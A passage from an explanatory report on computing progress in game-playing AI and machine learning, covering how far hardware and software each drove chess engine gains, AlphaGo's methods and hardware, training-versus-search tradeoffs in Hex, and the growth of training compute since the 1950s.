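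Rating lists offer another test, though hardware and software can be hard to separate there too. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the top rating's entire rise between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved some programs to a faster computer, and in the same update a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace separated the two effects by noting that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the new machine, while two other lists showed a jump for Rybka without any change of hardware.

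The new computer had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Judging by a second list, each doubling of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. This leaves only 0 to 30 points for doubling the processor speed, although chess programmers usually put it at 60.

Grace estimated from such evidence that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, but called the estimates very noisy. Chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year for four decades, or about 100 points in the two years it took hardware speed to double. If each doubling added 30 to 60 points, hardware accounted for 30% to 60% of the gain.

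Grace reached a similar estimate for Go, where programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In two sets of tests, programs gained roughly 100 points from each doubling of the compute per move, though the gains shrank as compute increased. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time. The regression by Thompson and colleagues implies a smaller gain of 74 points per doubling, so for Go there is less reason to think it exaggerates the value of compute. Part of the difference may arise because the tests used games between programs, while the regression used games against people.

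### Old programs against new ones

One can instead measure improvements in software by running an old and a new program on the same computer. Bob Hyatt, who wrote the open-source program Crafty, compared its 1995 and 2010 versions this way in *Final results* (Hyatt, 2010), a post on a forum for chess programmers. Each version played 30,000 games per run against the same opponents on the same hardware, and the 2010 version was 360 points stronger.

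Hyatt then estimated the hardware gain in three steps:

1. In 1995 a 90-megahertz Pentium searched 20,000 positions a second. In 2010 the same old version searched 30 million on a six-core processor.
2. Six cores working together repeat some of each other's work, so Hyatt counted them as 4.5. That cuts the new speed to 22.5 million and makes the hardware about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings.
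3. The old version lost 76 points when it had half the time per move, and another 88 with a quarter of the time. At about 80 points per doubling, ten doublings are worth 800.

By this estimate, hardware supplied roughly two thirds of Crafty's improvement. But the 800 points credited to hardware are an extrapolation from two halvings of speed to ten doublings. Hyatt did not particularly trust that figure or the 360 points credited to software. He trusted only that their ratio would not change much.

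The result also covers only one program, Crafty, which had fallen behind. Two versions of Crafty finished third and fourth in a world championship for microcomputers in 1996, but by 2010 Hyatt thought it was 200 to 300 points weaker than Rybka, then the leading program. Adding that gap raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 points and lowers hardware's share to between 55% and 59%.

Other programmers disputed the thousandfold speed-up before the test was finished. In the thread *harware vs software advances*, a programmer posting as Don noted that Rebel, another program from the 1990s, ran only 100 times faster on modern hardware. Crafty was designed for 64-bit processors, so the 32-bit Pentium of 1995 had slowed it down more than its rivals, and it gained more from the move to a modern chip. Hyatt answered that the figure was a real measurement of a competitive program on the hardware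 people used. Using Rebel's speed-up instead gives 6.6 doublings, or about 530 points, and lowers hardware's share from more than half to between 45% and 49%.

Matches between unequal machines suggest that software mattered more in the following years. In Swedish association results posted in the thread *Hardware vs Software*, Rybka 3 ran on a single 1.2-gigahertz core against two strong rivals that each had four 2.4-gigahertz cores. It scored 20–19 against one and 20–20 against the other. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tried a larger handicap after hearing a grandmaster and another strong player claim that chess programs had not really improved in ten years. He ran the new Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, on a quad-core desktop. The phone was about 50 times slower, while hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become only 16 times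 faster between 2006 and 2014. Komodo still won four games and drew two. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, and Silver was writing for the company that sells Komodo, but a 5–1 score for the slower machine is hard to explain without a large software gain.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) gives a more exact comparison for 2013 to 2021, using versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Over that period, good processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, going from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one.

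The eightfold gain from hardware equals three doublings of compute, and the 32-fold gain from software equals five. Running the new program on the new computer was like giving the old program about 256 times the compute, with hardware supplying three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

Measured in rating points instead, hardware accounts for between 23% and 33% of the improvement. The old version gained 189 points with eight times the compute. On equal hardware, the new version was ahead of the old one by 379 points on a public rating list and by 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where new versions play old ones and the differences come out larger. These gaps measure only the software gain, so the whole improvement is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. hippke put compute's share at 30% to 50% by dividing 189 by each gap alone, which leaves the hardware gain out of the total. All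 of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give another result.

| Comparison | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty only | 1995–2010 | 800 points | 360 points | 69% |
| Crafty, with software gain raised to Rybka's level | 1995–2010 | 800 points | 560–660 points | 55–59% |
| The same, with Rebel's speed-up | 1995–2010 | 530 points | 560–660 points | 45–49% |
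| Stockfish, in doublings of compute | 2013–2021 | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 38% |
| Stockfish, in rating points | 2013–2021 | 189 points | 379–631 points | 23–33% |

### Why there is no single share

Better measurements would narrow some of these ranges but would not produce one correct percentage, because the gains from hardware and software depend on each other. Suppose an old program has a rating of 2,400 on an old computer and 2,800 on a new one, while a new program has 2,700 on the old computer and 3,300 on the new one. The total gain is 900 points. If the hardware improves first, it adds 400 points, or 44% of the total. If the software improves first, the same hardware adds 600 points, or 67%. These ratings are invented, but real programs and computers probably interact in this way. In *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, a post from before the final results, Hyatt suspected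 that the 1995 version of Crafty would trail by less if every program in the test ran on a 1995 computer.

Diminishing returns add to the problem. In a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, hippke estimated that doubling the compute adds about 300 points when a program has very little, 70 in the range where programs usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. Searching one ply deeper often changes the choice of move when a program searches only a few plies ahead, but much less often when it already searches 30 plies. Hardware's share of the improvement therefore looks larger when measured on slow machines than on fast ones.

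Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs kept gaining about 73 points per doubling as their computing power grew 100-million-fold. If any one program gains less and less from each doubling, that rate could have held steady only because programmers kept replacing old programs with ones that made better use of faster hardware.

Programmers write for the computers they expect people to have. Almost no chess program before about 1996 could use several processors efficiently, since few users had more than one. Silver picked Deep Shredder 10 for the smartphone match partly because the older Shredder 8 could use only one of the desktop computer's four cores. Modern programs, in turn, can rely on hardware that old computers lacked. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated that Stockfish would play at Kasparov's 1997 level on a 486 personal computer from 1994, which implies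 that programs had come to need about a hundredth of the compute for the same strength. But the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, and almost no 486 had that much.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to measure this adaptation. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers, and suggested two matches between an old program and a new one:

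1. Run the old program on a computer of its own time, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
2. Run the new program on a modern computer, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

In Christiano's example, the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's compute to match the old program, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's compute to match the new one. Software has therefore become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the modern level. The remaining factor of 100 comes from adaptation to larger machines. Christiano noted that the first match may understate progress, because programmers have mostly stopped optimizing for very small computers. He wanted to use the results to estimate how quickly AI software might improve with much more research effort, and offered up to $10,000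 for a convincing version of the experiment.

The available results cover only parts of this test. The 486 estimate belongs to the first match and the factor of 32 to the second, but they compare different programs over different periods, so dividing one by the other does not measure adaptation. The second match is especially hard to run when the programs differ greatly in strength. hippke tried it with Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is much stronger but not by how much. Giving Rebel enough extra time to compete would have taken far more compute than hippke had.

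### Engines that learn to judge positions

Neural networks make it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and software. In older programs, such as Deep Blue, people wrote the formula for judging a position. Stockfish has used a neural network for this by default since version 12, released in 2020. Developers train the network in advance on large numbers of positions, and cheaper hardware lets them afford more training. Comparing programs on equal computers credits the whole benefit to software, because it measures only the compute used during play.

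This affects the Stockfish test, since version 13 had a neural network and version 3 did not. Some of the five doublings credited to software came from training that would have cost much more in 2013, so Christiano wanted to use a version from before Stockfish added the network. He also wanted to leave out opening books and endgame tables, which store moves worked out in advance, if making them took more compute than the old program's developers could have afforded.

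One reader of Christiano's proposal argued that training has become the main factor, citing the open-source Go program KataGo. KataGo can play at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, a level that older programs could not reach even on large clusters. The reader attributed most of the difference to hardware fast enough to train the network, since the search methods were comparatively old. Christiano doubted that neural networks were an entirely separate case and thought that other kinds of software could still offer evidence about how quickly such networks would improve.

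Chess programs with neural networks seem to gain from compute during play much as older programs do. In hippke's tests, the rating of Leela, which is built around a neural network, rose roughly with the logarithm of its compute, as Stockfish's did. Leela gained slightly more than traditional programs on fast hardware and lost more on slow hardware, partly because a network needs a certain amount of memory to run at all. A 1990s personal computer would therefore have gained less from such a program than a modern one does, even if it had the trained network.

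## Why did Go fall only in 2016, and how much computing did it take?

The hard part of Go was judging who was ahead, and more speed did little to solve it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue, but judged them with neural networks, which took billions of operations per position. By a rough count, AlphaGo used 100 to 3,000 times Deep Blue's computing power. Computing power that doubled every two years from 1997 to 2016 would have grown by a factor of about 700.

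### Why Deep Blue's method failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the factor by which the search tree grows each turn to the square root of these numbers.

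| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per turn | 35 | 250 |
| Growth of the tree per ply, with pruning | 5.9× | 15.8× |
| Extra plies from a thousandfold speed-up | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Plies searched in three minutes at Deep Blue's speed | 13.4 | 8.6 |

If computing speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold speed-up takes 20 years, and in Go it lets a program look only two or three moves further ahead. At Deep Blue's speed, a 12-ply search of a Go position would take 22 days. Even that search would miss a long ladder, a forced chain of captures that can run across the whole board and that beginners learn early.

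However, the number of moves was probably the smaller problem. Shogi, or Japanese chess, also has a much larger search tree than chess, and programs built like Deep Blue eventually beat its human champions. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) attributed Go's difficulty to the lack of a good evaluation function. A chess program can roughly score a position by adding up the values of its pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group survives, which may become clear only dozens of moves later. A deeper search doesn't help much if the program misjudges the positions at the end of it.

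### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so programmers began to judge a position by playing it out to the end many times, with random or quickly chosen moves, and counting how often each side won. A single playout, or rollout, gives almost no information, but the average of thousands is useful. Programs that used only this method played at a weak amateur level because they examined bad moves as much as good ones.

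In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next. The program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves that have done best so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree it has stored, it adds that position.
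3. It plays the game out from there with fast moves.
4. It records the result for every move on the path, which changes the choices in the next round.

The search tree grows deepest along promising lines, and no one has to write an evaluation function. With enough simulations, the search converges on perfect play.

A tournament run by DeepMind shows roughly how much Monte Carlo tree search improved Go programs. GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, had a rating of 431, while Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program built on Monte Carlo tree search, had 1,929. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one, a difference of five doublings. Other studies found that each doubling added 74 to 100 points in Go, so the extra processors would account for 370 to 500 points. That leaves at least about 1,000 points for the new search and its later refinements, which included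 move-choosing rules learned from expert games.

The best of these programs played at the level of strong amateurs, far below professionals. Rollouts often gave wrong evaluations of positions because the moves in them were chosen quickly and were poor. Neural networks could choose better moves. Maddison and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to predict expert players' moves, and it chose the expert's move in 55% of positions. Without looking ahead, it played as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move.

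### How AlphaGo learned to play

AlphaGo's networks were convolutional networks, a type developed for recognizing images, and treated the board as a 19-by-19 picture. Silver and colleagues trained them in three stages, each on 50 GPUs:

1. **A network that imitates people.** For three weeks, the policy network learned to predict moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an online server. Its best version reached 57% accuracy, compared with 44% for earlier work by other groups.
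2. **Improvement by self-play.** A copy of this network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day. After each batch, training made the moves of the winning side more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. **A network that estimates who is winning.** The value network learned for a week from 30 million positions and the results of the games they came from. When the team used whole human games, the network memorized the results instead of learning to judge new positions. They therefore had the self-play network generate 30 million separate games and took one position from each.

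The three training stages took about 1,450 GPU-days in total, or four years on a single GPU, not counting the computation used to generate the 30 million games. After training, one pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the self-play network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search guided by both kinds of network. At each step, it followed the move a with the highest value of

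Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly follows the policy network, so it ignores most of the 250 legal moves. As the counts grow, the average result matters more. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

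Every part of AlphaGo contributed to its strength. The full program had a rating of 2,890 on one machine. The rating fell by 813 points when a simpler rule replaced the policy network, by 713 without the rollouts, and by 474 without the value network. With rollouts alone and neither network, the rating was 1,457, below Crazy Stone's.

Speed still limited which networks were useful. The team tried a larger policy network that looked at each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. Without search, it won 69% of games against the network used in matches. But inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, leaving time for far fewer simulations.

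### What more hardware bought

Silver and colleagues also ran the same program on different amounts of hardware, which isolates the effect of run-time compute:

| Version | CPUs (ordinary processors) | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
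| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The distributed version with 176 GPUs was 250 points stronger than the full single machine, using 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs. That gain is about 55 points per doubling, less than the 74 that Thompson and colleagues' regression gives for Go. The last step, to 280 GPUs, added only 28 points.

In October 2015 the 176-GPU version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five faster, informal games. His rating was 2,908, about the same as AlphaGo's on a single machine with eight GPUs. The extra hardware raised AlphaGo's expected score against him from roughly 50% to 79%.

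### The machine that beat Lee Sedol

Many accounts give the wrong hardware for the match against Lee. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*, for example, reported 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. These figures come from the 2016 paper, published before the match, and describe the version that played Fan Hui.

DeepMind gave the hardware for the Lee match a year and a half later. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Lee ran on many machines with 48 tensor processing units, or TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. The same paper rates all the versions on one scale:

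| Version | Date | Chips running the networks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Sources disagree on how many TPUs Master used. Andy Okun, who reported from its May 2017 match against the top-ranked player Ke Jie, wrote that it ran on a single TPU. DeepMind's paper and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) both give four.

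AlphaGo Lee was almost 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan. At 55 points per doubling, it would have needed about 1,800 times the run-time compute to gain that much from hardware alone. In a chart by DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Lee's chips have a rated power of around 10,000 watts, compared with more than 40,000 for AlphaGo Fan's. TPUs do more neural-network arithmetic per watt than the GPUs did, but hardly enough to provide 1,800 times the compute on less power. Most of the gain probably came from larger networks, longer training and a value network that learned from AlphaGo's own games.

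Comparisons with Deep Blue are rougher still. Thompson and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo beat Lee with roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, which multiplies to 7,500 times the computing power, but they said the exact number of processors was unknown. The factor of 75 may come from the largest configuration in the 2016 paper, whose 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs add up to 73 times Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors. If so, the figure is based on a machine that didn't play Lee, counts CPUs and GPUs together although they are very different chips, and leaves out the 480 chess chips that did nearly all of Deep Blue's work.

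Okun reports that AlphaGo Lee examined about 100,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. But each position took far more computation. Based on the network's size (12 layers of 256 filters), one pass takes about 5 billion operations, while Deep Blue used the equivalent of at most 40,000 instructions per position. If every position went through one or both networks, AlphaGo Lee performed 0.5 to 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second. Deep Blue performed the equivalent of 0.3 to 5 trillion instructions a second, so AlphaGo Lee used about 100 to 3,000 times as much computing power.

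This estimate leaves out the rollouts and counts a chess instruction as equal to a multiplication inside a TPU. Its range is also too wide to show whether DeepMind used more or less hardware than Moore's law alone would have provided for the price of Deep Blue.

### Stronger play on fewer chips

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It had one network, which gave both move probabilities and an estimate of who was winning, and it used no rollouts. The program started with random play and improved by playing against itself. For every move, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network did by itself. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, and the improved network helped later searches find even better moves.

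AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after three days it won 100–0, using four TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Without search, evaluating the board only once per move, this network was rated 3,055, nearly as high as AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 GPUs.

Much of the computation had moved from the match into training. In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. At roughly 150 moves per game, that is nine years of search time, so more than a thousand searches must have been running at once. The 40-day version played 29 million games, which works out to about 10²³ operations.

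Better design helped too. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of layer added over 600 rating points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. DeepMind credited AlphaGo's falling power use first to better hardware and then to better algorithms.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games and 16 newer TPUs to train its network. Training for Go took 13 days, and AlphaZero then won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Each program played on four TPUs, so generating the training games took 1,250 times as many chips as playing. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement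 Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reported that training the network used 64 newer TPUs and that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, while the 2018 paper reported 16 TPUs and 30 hours.

In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 rating points. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Both programs used 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, so examining fewer positions doesn't mean it used less computation.

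### Trading training for search

The AlphaGo versions differ in too many ways to show how much run-time compute a given amount of training can replace. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this directly in Hex, a game where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. On boards up to 9 by 9, an existing program plays perfectly, which gives a fixed standard for ratings.

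Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and had the snapshots play each other. In the range where strength was rising, ten times the training compute added about 500 rating points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

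Jones then took snapshots trained with searches of 64 positions per move and had them play with anything from 1 to 512. Larger searches made the same network stronger. At a fixed level of play, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much run-time compute, until the search shrank to a single position. As a formula, with T for training compute,

run-time compute per move ∝ T^(−1.18).

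Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at run time than in training, since a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it may meet. But training happens once, and every move benefits from it. Suppose developers multiply training compute by ten and cut run-time compute by a factor of 15. This adds nine times the original training compute and removes 14/15 of the run-time compute, so it reduces total compute only if the system would otherwise have used about ten times as much compute in play as in training.

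A system that serves millions of people may pass that threshold, but a program built for a five-game match will not. DeepMind also had reason to train more because a match clock limits how long a program can search, while training can run for weeks beforehand.

How far the exchange rate applies beyond Hex is uncertain. Jones's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, around a millionth of AlphaGo Zero's training, and Jones warned that the smooth results might be peculiar to Hex. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that strength also rose predictably with training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's finding about training compute but doesn't test the exchange rate. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's results for small searches and accurately predicted the results for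 larger ones, but it too used only Hex.

### What Moore's law supplied

Cheaper chips made AlphaGo's training practical. If hardware of the same cost was 700 times slower in 1997, training that took 29 days on 50 GPUs would have taken about 57 years. The team could hardly have developed the method at that speed, since they had to train many networks to find out which worked. Google's TPUs then did more neural-network arithmetic for the same power, partly because they were designed for it.

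Monte Carlo tree search depended less on new hardware. AlphaGo's fast rollouts ran at about 1,000 a second on one processor thread. Judging by the growth in single-processor speed, a 1997 processor would have managed perhaps 20. Deep Blue's 30 general-purpose processors could then have run 100,000 rollouts in about three minutes, if the work could be divided among them without any loss of speed. With that many rollouts per move, the open-source program Pachi reached the rank of a good amateur, far stronger than any program in 1997. Computers were probably fast enough for a large improvement in Go nine years before anyone published Monte Carlo tree search.

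AlphaGo's networks also made a large difference on modest hardware. With a single GPU, it was about 250 points stronger than Crazy Stone. Beating Lee and then training AlphaZero took many more chips. Moore's law had made them cheaper, but DeepMind still had to get them from its owner. In *AlphaGo*, its announcement of the Fan Hui result, Google said the project needed "a huge amount of computing power" and had used Google's cloud extensively. Few other research groups could have used 5,000 TPUs for 13 days, as DeepMind did to train AlphaZero to play Go.

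## How fast has the compute used to train AI grown, and what paid for it?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to 1.41-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and developers paid for the rest by spending around 3.5 times as much each year. Before about 2010, training compute grew barely faster than chips improved.

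### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it. One method is to count the operations, using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, run the text through the model, and the other four work out how to change the parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

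GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count in the formula.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

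Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, a guide to the public database of AI models kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, a single V100 would have needed about 270 years to train the model.

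When enough details are public, the two methods give similar results. In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis of training runs, OpenAI applied both to AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew researchers to deep learning. AlexNet had trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Assuming 33% utilisation, that makes 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while a direct count of the operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. For the other systems, OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

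Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it can, because a hardware estimate depends on a guess about utilisation. A hardware estimate also depends on the number format, since a chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 but not which format they used, and this alone could change the estimate fourfold. Most developers used 32-bit numbers before 2019 and have since moved to shorter ones. Epoch AI counts every operation the same, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from the move to faster, less precise arithmetic.

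### Models whose developers disclose little

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, its 2023 model, or the compute used to train it. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. For a 95-day run at 33% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. This match is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's estimate also relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

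Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three classes, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" estimates could be up to 3 times too high or too low, "likely" ones up to 10 times, and "speculative" ones up to 31 times. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose estimate would typically be speculative.

If even the hardware is unknown, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. They use models with known training compute to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, then find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴. The method doesn't work for models that reason at length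 before answering, because they raise their scores with run-time compute. It also assumes that more training compute produces better models, so Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of whether it does.

Our World in Data, a research publication that charts the Epoch AI database, counted 1,102 notable models in December 2026 and found that about half had no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading ones.

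An error in one model's compute estimate distorts a long trend less than a short one. If two models were released ten years apart, and the estimate for the later one is three times too high, the yearly growth factor calculated from them is 12% too high. If they were released two years apart, it is 73% too high. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4 times a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. For 2010 to May 2024, its estimate was 4.1 times a year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

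### A trend that changed around 2012

*AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Training compute grew 300,000-fold over those five years, doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sixfold rise.

OpenAI attributed part of the growth to special-purpose chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, researchers ran large experiments on 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, but splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. After 2016 they found ways around this limit, such as processing far more examples between updates of the network. AlphaGo Zero could spread its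 games against itself across many chips because each game could run separately.

The sample favored fast growth because OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It listed some influential results with modest compute separately, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Training the paper's model took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

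In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added ten older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude when estimating the compute for these older systems, but compute grew so much over half a century that this imprecision hardly affects the growth rate. The "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell, are barely visible in the data.

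*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample, 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 21 months (range 17 to 29) for the 19 systems before 2010, and every 5.7 months (range 4 to 9) for 72 systems from 2010 onward. These results confirmed that growth accelerated around the start of deep learning, but the later rate was about 4.3-fold a year, much lower than OpenAI's 11.5-fold.

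The faster trend began without a sudden jump, and Sevilla and colleagues found almost the same growth rates whether they dated its start to 2010 or 2012. They also separated out 16 very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in 2015, that used about a hundred times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute for this group doubled every 9.9 months.

### AlphaGo Zero and the choice of models

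Alex Lyzhov made the main objection to OpenAI's trend in 2021. He added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled just after *AI and Compute* appeared. As Sevilla and colleagues summarize the argument, GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two systems.

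The rapid growth OpenAI found and the stall Lyzhov found both depend on AlphaGo Zero, which used so much compute for its time that the trend looks steep before it and flat after it. A line from AlexNet to GPT-3 gives a doubling time of just under five months, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found for the field as a whole. Lyzhov was therefore right that the 3.4-month trend had ended, but the stall is weak evidence about growth in other kinds of models, which still used far less compute than AlphaGo Zero and were catching up.

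Sevilla and colleagues explained the disagreement by saying that very large systems followed a separate trend, which the earlier analyses had too few systems to detect. But they first chose the large systems by intuition and only afterwards justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth of the large systems might be noise.

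In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI replaced the two groups with a simpler rule, counting a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Growth in these models' training compute had slowed around 2018, to 3.3 times a year with AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master in the sample and 4.2 times a year without them. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data. That makes sense for measuring the growth of models that learn mainly from existing data, but both systems belong in the sample when measuring how large the largest training run had become.

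The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. Much of this growth was catching up from a low starting point, because the first of these models were small compared with the largest AI systems of the time. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year after mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3.

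| Models measured | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 15 well-known systems with high compute | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| 72 milestone systems, without the very large ones | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
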